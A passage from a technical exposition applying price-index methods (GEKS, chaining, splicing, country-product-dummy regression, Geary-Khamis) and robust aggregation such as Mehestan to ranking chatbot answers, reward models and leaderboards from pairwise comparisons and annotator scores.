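Tran (2011), in *Pairwise Ranking*, proves that any two of three reasonable methods can rank the same items in opposite orders from the same comparisons. The methods are HodgeRank, which is GEKS when no pairs are missing; Saaty's eigenvector method; and the tropical eigenvector, which is one of the scales that minimize the largest single error. More generally, for any two of these methods and any two orders of the same four or more items, there is a table of comparisons from which one method produces the first order and the other produces the second.

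The theorem shows that such tables exist, but not how common they are. All three methods agree on a transitive table, so large differences require inconsistent data. Bradley-Terry, which is not one of the three, can also disagree with GEKS about which item is best, as the lopsided example shows.

Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues' experiments suggest that the methods usually differ much less. They took 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi, kept one pairwise comparison per person, and measured how closely each method's order matched the one it produced from the complete rankings. Least squares on log-odds, Bradley-Terry, the Borda count and several other methods performed about equally well. In simulations, Bradley-Terry did slightly better than the rest when the data came from a closely related model, but noticeably worse when the data came from a model in which only the order of the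 items matters. Developers can easily check whether the choice of method matters by running two methods on the same data. If the leading items change places, the result depends on the method, and the pairs with the largest cycle gaps are a good place to look for the reason.

### Do odds measure how much better an item is?

Whitfill and Slocum's objection that the frequency of a choice doesn't measure its importance applies to all these scales. One derivation of the Bradley-Terry model shows that the odds also depend on how reliably people choose. It assumes that in each comparison, the annotator perceives each item's value with a random error and chooses the item that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which usually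 produces a very similar scale.

The size of the errors therefore sets the unit of the scale. Suppose annotators choose B over A with odds of 2 to 1. If better instructions halve the size of their errors, the log-odds double and the odds become 4 to 1. B now appears to be worth four times as much as A instead of twice as much, though neither answer has changed.

Comparisons can also appear to clash only because some are harder than others. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 4, but A and C differ so much in style that annotators' errors are twice as large when they compare them. The odds of C over A are then 2 instead of 4, which reproduces the three-response example. The cycle gap would come from the difficulty of one comparison, and both GEKS and Bradley-Terry would wrongly move C closer to A.

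Sun and colleagues reply that developers often need only the right order. If a system generates 20 answers and picks the one with the highest reward, any scale with the same order picks the same answer. But the order isn't enough to compare averages. Suppose one model always gives a middling answer, while another gives the worst and best answers equally often. If the worst, middling and best answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the erratic model has the higher average. If the rewards are 0, 2 and 3, the order is the same but the steady model has the higher average. Training usually maximizes an average reward, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order.

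Siththaranjan and colleagues show that choices rank items correctly by average value if the deviations from each item's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every item, and if that distribution's shape is not too unusual. These conditions are plausible when annotators share the same goals and differ only through small mistakes. They fail for the Pell Grant answer because people's opinions vary much more about it than about most others. Odds are therefore a better guide to quality among similar answers than to the importance of different kinds of improvement.

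### Asking annotators how much better

Developers can also ask annotators how strongly they prefer one option. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* trains reward models on ties and on grades such as "slightly better" by turning each grade into a preference probability. Finer grades improved the reward models on data both like and unlike the training data, and including some ties also improved them. But each grade is still coded as a probability. "Slightly better" might be coded as 60%, which gives odds of 1.5, so the developer's choice of probability determines how large a step the grade represents.

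Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that reducing grades to plain choices can recover the order of items more accurately, and report supporting results on film ratings. This follows from their model, which assumes that the difference in quality between two items affects which one wins but has no further effect on the grade once the winner is known. A narrow win is then as good evidence as a large one, so the grades add only noise. Developers can test whether this assumption fits their own annotators by checking whether the winner's average grade is higher on pairs with more lopsided win rates. If it is, the grades contain information that plain choices lose.

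Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, assume that it is higher. In their family of models, the probability of a grade r, when one item's score exceeds the other's by d, is proportional to

f(r) × e^(r × d).

The function f, called the root law, describes the grades people give when comparing two equally good items. A positive difference in scores makes high grades more likely and low grades less likely. If the only grades are −1 and 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, apart from the unit of the scores.

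GEKS belongs to the same family as Bradley-Terry. Suppose the root law, which is the distribution of grades between equally good items, is normal. Grades are then normally distributed around a multiple of the score difference d, and maximum likelihood becomes least squares on the grades. When annotators have compared every pair, each item's score is the mean of its row of grades, which is what GEKS gives when the grades are treated as log ratios. Bradley-Terry and GEKS therefore differ in what they assume about how people grade equally good items.

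The choice of root law determines how far one mistaken grade can move the scores. Fageot and colleagues add a prior that pulls every score towards zero, and prove that one comparison then has a limited effect on the scores if the grades have a maximum. With a normal root law, grades have no maximum, so a single absurd grade can move the scores by any amount. This is a reason for developers to cap the grades if they use GEKS on graded comparisons.

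The root law also determines how large a score difference each average grade implies. With grades from −1 to 1, a uniform root law makes all grades equally likely when two items are equally good. An average grade of 0.5 then corresponds to a score difference of about 1.8, and an average of 0.9 to a difference of 10, which is more than five times as large. With a normal root law, the second difference would be only 1.8 times the first.

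Tournesol, an online platform where people compare videos to say which it should recommend more often, uses the uniform version with 21 possible grades. In Fageot and colleagues' simulations with 500 items, more grades gave more accurate scores, and they describe 21 as a compromise between precision and ease of use. The simulated annotators followed the model exactly, so the results don't show how well real people use 21 grades. The model also doesn't make one person's grade equal to another's, so Tournesol computes separate scores for each contributor before combining them.

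## Chaining comparisons as items and annotators change

The models on a leaderboard usually change as developers release new ones and withdraw old ones, and the voters change from year to year. If no annotator compared two models directly, a developer can multiply the comparisons along a path between them. Economists call this chaining and use it mostly for prices over time, where products also enter and leave the market.

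### Choosing which comparisons to link

A set of n items has n^(n−2) spanning trees. Four items have 16, of which four are stars and 12 are chains with the items in a line. Each tree gives a transitive scale, but the scales can differ, as those from the three stars did in the three-response example.

GEKS averages over all the trees, while Hill's method picks one. Months have a natural order to follow, but as Balk points out, countries do not, and neither do answers. Hill therefore measures a distance between every pair of countries and keeps the tree with the smallest total distance, called the minimum spanning tree. A simple procedure finds it:

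1. Sort the pairs from closest to farthest.
2. Go down the list and keep each pair unless it would close a loop.
3. Stop when n−1 pairs remain in the tree, and chain the bilateral indexes along it.

Hill's distance is the Paasche-Laspeyres spread, the absolute value of log(Laspeyres/Paasche). If these two equally plausible formulas nearly agree, the choice of formula hardly matters for that pair. In the loop example with the doctor, the spread (in natural logarithms) is 0.97 for A and B, 0.71 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. The tree therefore links B to C and A to C. Chaining Fisher indexes along it makes B worth 1.75 times A, compared with 2 in the direct comparison and 1.91 under GEKS.

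Hill tested the method on price surveys from 1980 to 1996, with between 24 and 34 countries. According to Balk, the trees changed from survey to survey, though they produced similar clusters of countries, and the final indexes depended less on the tree than one might suspect. If the tree were stable, statisticians could work it out once and then collect data for only n−1 comparisons in later rounds, so the changes weaken one practical argument for the method.

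A larger test, by Hajargasht, Hill and colleagues (2017) in *Spatial Chaining in International Comparisons of Prices and Real Incomes*, used 2011 data on 156 countries and gave less favourable results. In a sample of 14 countries, two reasonable distance measures produced trees that shared only six of their 13 links. Some paths were also long and implausible. With all 156 countries, one tree linked the Philippines to Vietnam through 13 others, including Guatemala, Greece and Malta. Another tree put Ethiopia's consumption per head at $628, compared with $878 under GEKS.

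The researchers counted the pairs of countries whose price index fell between that pair's own Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. They also left out one country at a time and measured how much the other results changed.

| Method | Pairs within the bounds, out of 11,994 | Median standard error when countries drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning tree, Paasche-Laspeyres spread | 9,296 | 0.972 |
| Minimum spanning tree, price dissimilarity | 10,816 | 0.639 |
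| Union of shortest paths, price dissimilarity | 11,357 | 0.161 |
| GEKS | 11,305 | 0.046 |

Hajargasht and colleagues prefer the third method. It finds the path with the smallest total distance between each pair of countries, keeps every comparison on at least one of these paths, and fits a scale to those comparisons by least squares. Its advantage over GEKS on the bounds is tiny, at 52 pairs, and it is more sensitive to which countries take part.

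A developer can compromise between using one tree and using all of them. Hajargasht and colleagues rank the pairs by distance and give each a weight of (1/rank)^x in a weighted GEKS calculation. With x = 0, all the weights are equal and the result is ordinary GEKS. As x grows, the result approaches that of the minimum spanning tree, and x = 10 gives a good approximation.

### Measuring the distance between answers or models

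The Paasche-Laspeyres spread is risky to use with annotators because it can be zero when they disagree. Suppose one annotator judges B to be worth 4 times A and another judges them equal, and the first annotator's weight is 0.2 at A and 0.5 at B. The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes are then both 1.6. Hajargasht and colleagues prefer price dissimilarity measures, one of which is the weighted variance of the log price relatives. For annotators, this is the weighted variance of their log ratios, which is zero only if all annotators with nonzero weight agree.

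But a pair with a single annotator also has zero variance, so the procedure would pick the least tested comparisons first. In the three-response example, all three distances would be zero and the choice of tree would be arbitrary. The distance therefore has to depend on the number of judgments, as the approximate variance of the log-odds, 1/(n × p(1−p)), does for yes-or-no choices. This variance is 0.01 for a pair with 400 votes that split evenly, and 0.05 for a pair with 400 votes that split 95% to 5%.

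This measures only the precision of a comparison. Two models may have been compared thousands of times, but by different kinds of users or on different prompts than the rest of the leaderboard. A developer could add a penalty for pairs with few annotators or prompts in common with other pairs. Price statisticians have a similar measure that penalises pairs of months with few products in common.

### Chain drift

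Chaining can go wrong even when every link is reasonable. In the loop example, the Törnqvist links from A to B, B to C and C to A multiply to about 1.19. Suppose A, B and C are successive versions of a chatbot, and the developer then restores version A and goes through the same cycle again. If the developer chains each version to the one before, A's value grows with every round:

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
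|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained value of A | 1 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 1.68 | 2 |

Each round multiplies the value of answer A by 2^(1/4), so its value doubles after four rounds even though neither the answer nor anyone's opinion of it has changed, an error called chain drift. The Fisher index would reach 1.69 and the Laspeyres index about 49, while the Jevons index would stay at 1.

The algebra shows where the drift comes from. Let x be an annotator's log value for an item and w the annotator's weight there. With the Törnqvist index, that annotator adds this amount to the log of the round trip:

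½ × [x(A) × (w(C) − w(B)) + x(B) × (w(A) − w(C)) + x(C) × (w(B) − w(A))].

Each item's value multiplies the change in weight between the other two items, so fixed weights produce no drift. The formula also gives the area of the triangle we get by plotting the annotator's weight on the horizontal axis and log value on the vertical axis. The doctor's three points are (0.75, 0), (0.25, 2) and (0.5, 0). Their triangle has a base of 0.25 and a height of 2, so its area is 0.25, which means a drift of a quarter of a doubling per round. Going around the loop in the opposite direction reverses the sign of the drift.

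### Gradual change and sudden swings

Chaining agrees exactly with the direct comparison when an annotator's weight and log value both change in equal steps from one version to the next, because the triangle's points then lie on a straight line and enclose no area. Drift appears when the points move away along one path and return along a different one.

Price statisticians reached a similar conclusion from experience. An international manual recommended chaining each period to the next, because adjacent periods share the most products. *Imputation CCDI Index Revisited* (2019) calls this good advice when prices and quantities follow smooth trends. Scanner data, the records of purchases at shop tills, often don't. People stock up during a sale and buy less than usual afterwards, so a product's share of spending doesn't return to normal when its price does. When fluctuations are this strong,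 chained indexes typically show trends "too large to be credible", as Diewert (2021) writes in *Chain drift problem and multilateral indices*.

In *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025) used eight years of British household purchases in 178 product categories to measure the problem. By the last month, only 32% of spending was on products that people had also bought in the first month, which is a strong reason to chain. But the monthly chained Törnqvist index fell by 16% between 2012 and 2019, while GEKS, applied to Törnqvist indexes for all 96 months at once, rose by 2.5%. A direct comparison with the first month gave nearly the same result as GEKS. In ten categories, the chained index fell by more than half.

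Chaining quarters instead of months reduced the drift. Linking each month to the most similar earlier month, which applies Hill's idea to time, helped only slightly because the most similar month was often the previous one. The median category's gap from GEKS shrank from −0.13 to −0.09 percentage points a month.

A burst of unusual voters on a leaderboard is the counterpart of a sale in a price index. When a company releases a new coding model, many programmers may vote for a few weeks and then leave. Their share of the votes rises and falls while the set of models also changes, so a scale that links each month only to the previous one could drift. The risk of drift is much lower when a stable panel judges gradually improving versions.

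### Rolling windows and splices

Applying GEKS to all periods at once prevents drift, but each new period changes the results for the old ones. Statistical offices avoid this because pensions, benefits and wage contracts depend on published inflation figures. Diewert and Shimizu call the task of joining new results to old ones the extension problem. The usual solution is a rolling window, which works as follows for monthly versions of a chatbot and a window of four months:

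1. Apply GEKS to versions 1 to 4 and publish the values, say 1, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.30.
2. When version 5 arrives, drop version 1 and apply GEKS to versions 2 to 5. Suppose this gives 1, 1.12, 1.15 and 1.25, with version 2 as the unit.
3. Choose a version that both windows contain as the link. Multiply its published value by the value of version 5 relative to it in the new window.
4. Publish only the new figure for version 5, and leave the old figures alone.

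The choice of link matters because the two windows give different results for versions 2 to 4. Linking at version 4 gives 1.30 × 1.25/1.15 = 1.41, linking at version 3 gives 1.34, and linking at version 2 gives 1.38. Statisticians call linking at the latest shared period a movement splice and linking at the earliest a window splice. A half splice uses the middle of the window. The mean splice takes the geometric mean of the results from all possible links, which reduces the influence of any one odd period. Here it also gives 1.38.

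Splicing is a kind of chaining, so some drift returns. With a 25-month window and the mean splice, Fox and colleagues found a median drift of only −0.01 percentage points a month, or about 1.3 points over the eight years. The type of splice made little difference for GEKS. Drift was greater in categories where products came and went quickly, but all the factors they measured explained only about 13% of the differences in drift between categories. A window should also cover more than a full seasonal cycle. The same may apply to chatbot comparisons if, for example, students vote mainly during term.

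Willenborg suggests giving comparisons between distant months less weight, because they share fewer products. A developer who does this should fit the scale by least squares rather than use row means over nearby months. If each version is worth twice the one before, its mean log ratio to itself and its two neighbours is zero, so the row means would show no progress.

Official use of these methods has grown slowly. *Substitution Bias in Multilateral Methods for CPI Construction using Scanner Data* (Diewert and Fox, 2017) reported limited use in the Netherlands and New Zealand and plans to use them in Australia. According to its guidance, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) now applies GEKS to Törnqvist indexes for its scanner data. It introduced grocery scanner data in March 2026. It planned for these data to cover half of the groceries market, with price collectors still covering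 the rest (ONS, 2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses a chained Törnqvist formula without GEKS for one of its consumer price indexes.

### Linking groups without changing their internal results

The International Comparison Program faces a similar problem across regions. Each region compares its own countries, and the program must then place them all on one global scale without changing any ratio within a region. This rule is called within-region fixity. One reason for it is political, since the European Union uses its parities to calculate budget contributions and wants only one official set. The other is that comparisons within a region are probably more reliable, because neighbouring countries price more of the same products.

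Hill (2016), in *A least squares approach to imposing within-region fixity*, proposes a method that also suits separate pools of annotators. Suppose one large pool has compared models P1 and P2, another has compared Q1 and Q2, and a smaller mixed pool has compared all four. The steps are:

1. Apply GEKS within each group.
2. Apply GEKS to all four models.
3. Divide each model's overall value by its value within its group.
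4. Take the geometric mean of these ratios in each group, and multiply the group's internal values by it.

| Model | Value within group | Overall GEKS value | Ratio | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P2 | 2 | 2.42 | 1.21 | 2 |
| Q1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Q2 | 3 | 14.52 | 4.84 | 12 |

The geometric means are 1.1 for the first group and 4.4 for the second, so the second group's values are multiplied by 4 relative to the first's. P2 is still worth twice P1, and Q2 three times Q1. Among all scales that keep these ratios, this one has the smallest sum of squared log differences from the overall GEKS values.

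Like GEKS, the method averages over routes. The four routes from P1 to Q1, which differ in which model from each group serves as the link, give 4, 3.31, 4.84 and 4, and the geometric mean of these is 4. Each group has equal influence on the link whatever its size, so a model in a group of two counts twice as much as a model in a group of four.

The 2011 round of the program used a different method, which takes each region's share of world income from the global comparison and divides it among the region's countries. In Hill's test on 2005 data, the choice of method made little difference for most regions but changed incomes per head in the Commonwealth of Independent States by 8.6% on average. The least squares method suits annotators' values better because models have no total income to divide.

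If two pools have judged some of the same items, the developer can link them without a mixed study. Suppose the old pool valued two shared answers at 2 and 8, and the new pool values them at 1 and 2. The old-to-new ratios are 2 and 4, so the developer multiplies the new pool's values by their geometric mean, 2.83. The gap between the ratios shows that the pools disagree about the answers' relative values, not only about the unit. With only one shared answer, the developer would have found a factor of 2 or 4 and could not have detected this disagreement.

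### Elo ratings and the order of games

Many leaderboards have used Elo ratings, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. Elo updates ratings after every game instead of fitting all the results at once. If models i and j have ratings R(i) and R(j), the expected result for i is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i))/400)).

After the game, i's rating changes by k × (S − p), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and k controls the size of the update.

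The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the games. Suppose two models start at 1,000, k is 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A is then the favourite, so when B wins, A loses 17.5 points and ends at 998.5, while B ends at 1,001.5. If B wins first, A ends ahead. The Bradley-Terry model rates them equally in both cases because it uses only win totals. Giving recent games more influence makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes, but a released model with fixed weights stays the same.

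*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compares Elo with three other systems. Glicko extends Elo with a measure of each rating's uncertainty, which shrinks as a model plays more games. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move between models, usually to the winner of a match. The comparison used 244,978 votes on 57 models from Chatbot Arena, where each model had from 954 to 30,416 matches, and 2,858 votes on 11 models from SLAM, where each model had about 500.

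They first counted sets of three models in which one usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third, and checked whether each ranking kept that order. They then fitted each system to three quarters of the votes and scored how closely its expected wins matched the actual wins in the remaining quarter, with 1 as a perfect score.

| System | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
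|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Elo predicted best on the Arena data, but Daynauth and colleagues still advise against it because its rankings were unstable. A common fix is to shuffle the order of the games many times and average the ratings, but two runs of 10,000 shuffles each ranked Llama 2 7B Chat and StableLM Zephyr 3B in opposite orders. The results also changed a lot with k, which sets how much each game changes a rating. The researchers recommend Glicko for large datasets with uneven numbers of matches and Bradley-Terry otherwise.

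The study's explanation for Bradley-Terry's lower prediction score is that it overrates strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo. This is hard to reconcile with Bradley-Terry's equations, which make each model's expected wins on the fitted data equal its actual wins. The low score may be partly due to how the study fitted Bradley-Terry or scored its predictions. Glicko's advantage for new models is easier to explain, since a model that wins its first few matches should not go straight to the top.

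### Adding and retiring models

A new model needs comparisons with several existing ones, preferably of similar strength, so that one odd result doesn't determine its place. Adding it also changes the GEKS values of models already on the leaderboard, because it provides another indirect comparison between every pair.

Retiring a model removes a route. When annotators have compared every pair of n models, deleting one changes the log value of B relative to A by

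(GEKS value − value through the deleted model) / (n − 1),

with both values in logarithms. If the route through the deleted model is off by one doubling and there are 57 models, the ratio of B to A changes by only about 1.2%. With three models, it changes by 41%. Hajargasht and colleagues' test with missing countries supports using GEKS here, since it was the least sensitive of the methods they tried and the minimum spanning trees were the most sensitive.

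Real leaderboards don't compare every pair of models, which makes retiring a model riskier. If the only model compared with both the 2024 and the 2026 models is removed along with its votes, nothing connects the two groups. A leaderboard can avoid this by hiding retired models but keeping their votes in the calculation. Before a model goes offline, the developer can also collect direct comparisons between the older and newer models that remain. The old votes still reflect the users and prompts of their time, so they connect the groups less reliably if either has changed.

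### Yearly preference rounds

For yearly rounds of preference data, the safest design is to have each year's annotators judge some answers from several earlier years, not only the year before. These judgments provide the comparisons for a GEKS window. They also let the developer test directly for drift by comparing the chained change over three years with the change annotators see when they judge the oldest and newest answers side by side. ONS guidance describes choosing link months to match as many products as possible, and a developer can likewise favour answers that many people have judged and can still judge over answers to questions about current events, which make poor links.

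The linking answers should cover the main topics and avoid the extremes of quality. Choosing last year's highest-scoring answers is particularly risky because some of them scored well by luck. Their scores will tend to fall when new annotators judge them. Linking will then correct for that fall as if the scale had become stricter, which will raise the scores of all the new answers. Repeating this every year would steadily inflate scores.

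Even good links assume that the old answers' average value stays constant, which comparisons can't test. If people come to expect more from chatbots, all the old answers may lose value by the same proportion, leaving their ratios unchanged. A linked scale can therefore show that new answers are better than old ones, but not whether people are more satisfied.

Leaderboard developers can revise past scores more freely than statistical offices can, because few contracts depend on leaderboard scores. They can usually recalculate the whole history when new votes arrive and publish dated versions. A frozen, spliced series is useful when someone has committed to a number in advance, for example when a company has a rule that it will release a model only if it reaches a certain score.

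## Bringing annotators with different scales onto one scale

A developer can link two pools of annotators through shared answers with one conversion factor. Individual annotators can differ as much as pools do, so each annotator needs a factor too. One person's 2 may mean the same as another's 9, and the two may have scored mostly different answers. To find the factors, the developer can treat annotators as countries, their points as currencies and the answers as goods.

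### The country-product-dummy model

Price statisticians often convert currencies with a regression called the country-product-dummy model. Balk traces it to Summers, who proposed it in 1973 to deal with missing prices. It assumes that, apart from random errors, every country has the same relative prices. For annotators, the model is

log score = annotator effect + item effect + error.

The annotator effect is the logarithm of that person's unit, and the item effect is the logarithm of the item's value on the common scale. Price statisticians mainly want the country effects, while a developer mainly wants the item effects, but the regression gives both. One way to fit it is to alternate between them:

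1. Set every annotator's unit to 1.
2. Divide each score by its annotator's unit, and value each item at the geometric mean of its converted scores.
3. Divide each score by its item's value, and set each annotator's unit to the geometric mean of the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the annotators in the three-response example had given points instead of ratios. Each scored two responses and gave one twice as many points as the other. The table shows their scores, with the fitted scores in brackets.

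| | A | B | C | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 10 (11.2) | 20 (17.8) | | 11.2 |
| Annotator 2 | | 3 (3.4) | 6 (5.3) | 2.1 |
| Annotator 3 | 1 (0.9) | | 2 (2.2) | 0.9 |
| Value | 1 | 1.59 | 2.52 | |

Plain averages of the points would be 5.5 for A, 11.5 for B and 4 for C. C would come last because annotator 1, who scores generously, never saw it. Yet both annotators who scored C preferred it to the other answer they scored. The model corrects for the annotators' different scales and puts C first. It also makes one of annotator 3's points worth about 12.6 of annotator 1's.

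Because the model is a regression, it also gives standard errors, which a developer can use to see which values rest on little evidence. Here, the standard error of B's value relative to A is 0.47 doublings. The model fits five numbers to six scores, leaving only one degree of freedom, so the usual 95% interval for B runs from about 1/40 of A to 100 times A. If four annotators instead of one had scored A and C at 1 and 2, the standard error would fall to 0.16 doublings for C relative to A and 0.25 for B relative to A.

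These standard errors assume that the errors are independent and have the same variance. Balk cites work by Rao in which allowing for correlation between countries' errors changed the results markedly. Annotators who share a background or misread the instructions in the same way may also make correlated errors, which would usually make the standard errors too small.

Balk also suggests adding quality characteristics to the model, so that countries don't have to price exactly the same products. A developer could similarly replace item effects with the effects of an answer's features, such as its length or topic. This could connect annotators who have no answers in common, if the features explain most of the differences in value.

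### When the regression agrees with GEKS

The item values in the table are the same as the GEKS values for the three-response example. To see why, consider an annotator who scored m items. For any set of item values, the best annotator effect is the average gap between the log scores and the log values. With this effect, the annotator's squared errors add up to

(1/m) × sum over pairs of items of (observed log ratio − fitted log ratio)².

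The regression is therefore least squares on all the annotators' log ratios, with a weight of 1/m on each ratio. It agrees with GEKS applied to Jevons indexes in several cases:

- Every annotator scored every item.
- Every annotator scored the same number of items, and every pair of items has the same number of annotators in common, as in the table.
- The scores fit the model perfectly, with enough shared items to connect everyone.

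Otherwise, the results can differ. With four annotators on A and C, plain GEKS still makes C worth 2.52 times A. The regression gives 2.16, as does GEKS with each pair weighted by its number of annotators. Weighted GEKS and the regression differ when some people score far more items than others. Someone who scores ten items supplies 45 ratios, so counting ratios equally would give that person 45 times the weight of someone who scores two. The regression gives only nine times the weight, which is more reasonable because the 45 ratios come from ten scores.

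A developer can also apply GEKS to the annotators. The conversion rate between two annotators is the geometric mean of the ratios of their scores on shared items, and GEKS makes these rates transitive. In the table, annotator 1 gives 6.67 times as many points as annotator 2 on answer B, and annotator 2 gives three times as many as annotator 3 on answer C. Multiplying these rates gives 20 between annotators 1 and 3, but their scores on answer A give 10, so the cycle gap is again a factor of two. GEKS gives the same units as the regression. Balk shows that the two methods are connected in general for prices. Subtracting the regression's equations for two countries and weighting by spending gives their Törnqvist index, and fitting all these indexes by least squares gives GEKS.

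### Geary-Khamis and the largest participant

The Geary-Khamis method also finds units and item values together, but with arithmetic averages. Geary proposed it in 1958 and Khamis popularized it. It values every country's goods at one set of "international prices", so the values of different goods can simply be added up. In a price comparison, the weights are the quantities that countries buy. If the items are whole models, the nearest counterpart is q, the number of a model's answers that an annotator scored. The equations are then

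value of item = [sum over annotators of q × score/unit] / [sum over annotators of q],

unit of annotator = [sum over items of q × score] / [sum over items of q × value].

Each depends on the other, so a computer solves them together. The method takes no logarithms, so a score of zero causes no difficulty.

The drawback of Geary-Khamis is that annotators who score more answers pull the common values further towards their own. Suppose annotator 1 scores 90 answers from each of two models, giving 10 points to each of A's and 20 to each of B's. Annotator 2 scores ten from each, giving 4 points to each of A's and 2 to each of B's. Annotator 1 values B at twice A and annotator 2 values it at half A, so giving these ratios equal weight would make the models worth the same. Geary-Khamis makes B worth 1.73 times A. Doubling all of annotator 1's points would change nothing, because each point would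 then be worth half as much on the common scale, so the pull comes entirely from the number of answers scored.

Balk explains that when one country is much larger than the rest, the method nearly reduces to valuing everyone's goods at that country's prices. This tends to overstate other countries' consumption, because people buy more of what is cheap at home, and those goods may be expensive in the large country. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect. Khamis denied that any country is large enough in all goods to produce it. Hill tested a version that weights countries equally, using data on 64 countries, and found a smaller effect.

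The country-product-dummy model has the same problem if each answer's score counts once, because it then makes B worth 1.74 times A. In the version Balk describes, each country's weights are its spending shares and add up to 1, so a large country counts no more than a small one. Giving each annotator a total weight of 1, split equally between A and B, makes A and B worth the same. Giving annotator 1 more weight for scoring more answers is easier to defend when "annotator 1" is a pool of 90 people than when it is one person who works quickly.

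### Why normalizing each annotator separately fails

The log model fits one number per annotator, the size of their unit, and assumes that zero points means the same to everyone. On a five-point scale, annotators may differ both in how strict they are and in how widely they spread their scores. Fitting the model to the raw scores instead of their logarithms corrects for strictness but not spread, so each annotator needs two numbers.

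A common shortcut is min-max normalization, which rescales each person's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. This works if everyone scores every item and agrees on its value. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can fail badly when people score only some of the items, even if everyone is honest and agrees completely.

Suppose 100 items have true values of 1, 2, 3, ..., 100, and each annotator scores items 1 and 2 and one other item. The normalized scores are 0, 0.02 and 1 if the third item is item 50, and 0, 0.01 and 1 if it is item 100. Items 3 to 100 therefore all get a merged score of 1, even though their true values differ. As the numbers of items and annotators grow, the correlation between the merged scores and the true values approaches zero.

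The theorem covers min-max normalization, dividing by the standard deviation and any other reasonable method that uses only one person's scores at a time. It also covers the usual ways of merging the results, such as the mean and the median. But the scores for items 1 and 2 contain the missing information. Everyone agrees on the true gap between these items, but it is 1/49 in one person's normalized scores and 1/99 in the other's, so the second person's scores must be stretched by a factor of 99/49 relative to the first's.

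### How Mehestan works

Allouah and colleagues' algorithm, Mehestan, uses such shared gaps to find a common scale. Suppose half of the annotators score answers A, B and C at 1, 2 and 3 out of 5, while the other half score B, C and D at 10, 30 and 90 out of 100. They agree completely: the step from A to B equals the step from B to C, and the step from C to D is three times as large. Mehestan works as follows:

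1. Normalize each person's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each two annotators, take every pair of items that both scored without a tie. Divide the second person's gap by the first person's, and average these ratios. Between B and C, the first group's gap is 0.5 and the second group's is 0.25, so the ratio is 0.5 in one direction and 2 in the other.
3. Average each annotator's ratios to everyone, counting a ratio of 1 to people with the same scale. This gives a factor of 0.75 for the first group and 1.5 for the second. Multiply their scores by these factors.
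4. Find the average difference between any two annotators' rescaled scores on shared items. Average these differences over everyone, and shift each annotator's scores by the result.
5. Merge the scores for each item with a robust version of the median.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, normalized | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | |
| Second group, normalized | | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| First group, times 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | |
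| Second group, times 1.5 | | 0 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| First group, shifted | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.56 | |
| Second group, shifted | | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.69 |

The two groups now agree on B and C, and the steps between the four answers have the correct proportions of 1, 1 and 3. Averaging the normalized scores would have put C 0.625 of the way from A to D instead of the correct 0.4.

The averages over annotators in steps 3 and 4 and the median in step 5 are robust versions that limit any one person's influence. An ordinary mean has no such limit. An ordinary median can also jump, because if half of the annotators score an item 0 and half score it 10, one more person can decide between them. Mehestan's median is instead the number z that minimizes

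z²/(2L) + sum over annotators of |z − score|.

The first term pulls z towards zero, and each annotator can move z by at most L. If L is 0.1 and everyone scores an item at 5, the result is 0.1 with one annotator, 1 with ten, and 5 with 50 or more. Mehestan computes its robust mean by limiting each input to an interval around this kind of median and then averaging. The interval widens as the number of annotators grows, so with enough annotators it contains every input and the result is the ordinary mean.

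### What the theorem guarantees

Allouah and colleagues prove that removing any one annotator changes each item's final score by at most L, so ten malicious annotators can move it by at most 10L. The proof divides this bound among three steps, with L/7 for scaling, 5L/7 for shifting and L/7 for merging.

They also prove that Mehestan recovers unanimous preferences, up to a change of unit and zero, on two conditions. First, every two annotators must share at least two items that neither of them scored equally. Second, the number of annotators who score each item must be greater than

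(8/L) × (largest gap between item values / smallest nonzero gap)².

In the example with answers A to D, the largest gap is five times the smallest, so L = 0.1 requires 2,000 annotators per answer. The guarantee may need up to seven times as many, because the proof applies the robust mean with the full allowance L, while the algorithm applies it with only L/7. These are worst-case numbers, and Mehestan can work with far fewer annotators.

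The first condition explains why one round of averaging is enough. Suppose the same true gap appears as s(n) on annotator n's normalized scale. The ratio from n to another annotator m is then s(m)/s(n), and averaging over all m gives

factor of n = (average of s over everyone) / s(n).

Multiplying n's scores by this factor turns the gap into the average of s, which is the same for every annotator only if each annotator's average includes the same people.

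In their main experiment, Allouah and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, each scoring a random share of 300 items. To make the missing data uneven, they removed the scores that half of the annotators gave to the best fifth of items and the scores that the other half gave to the worst fifth. They then measured how strongly the merged scores correlated with the true values.

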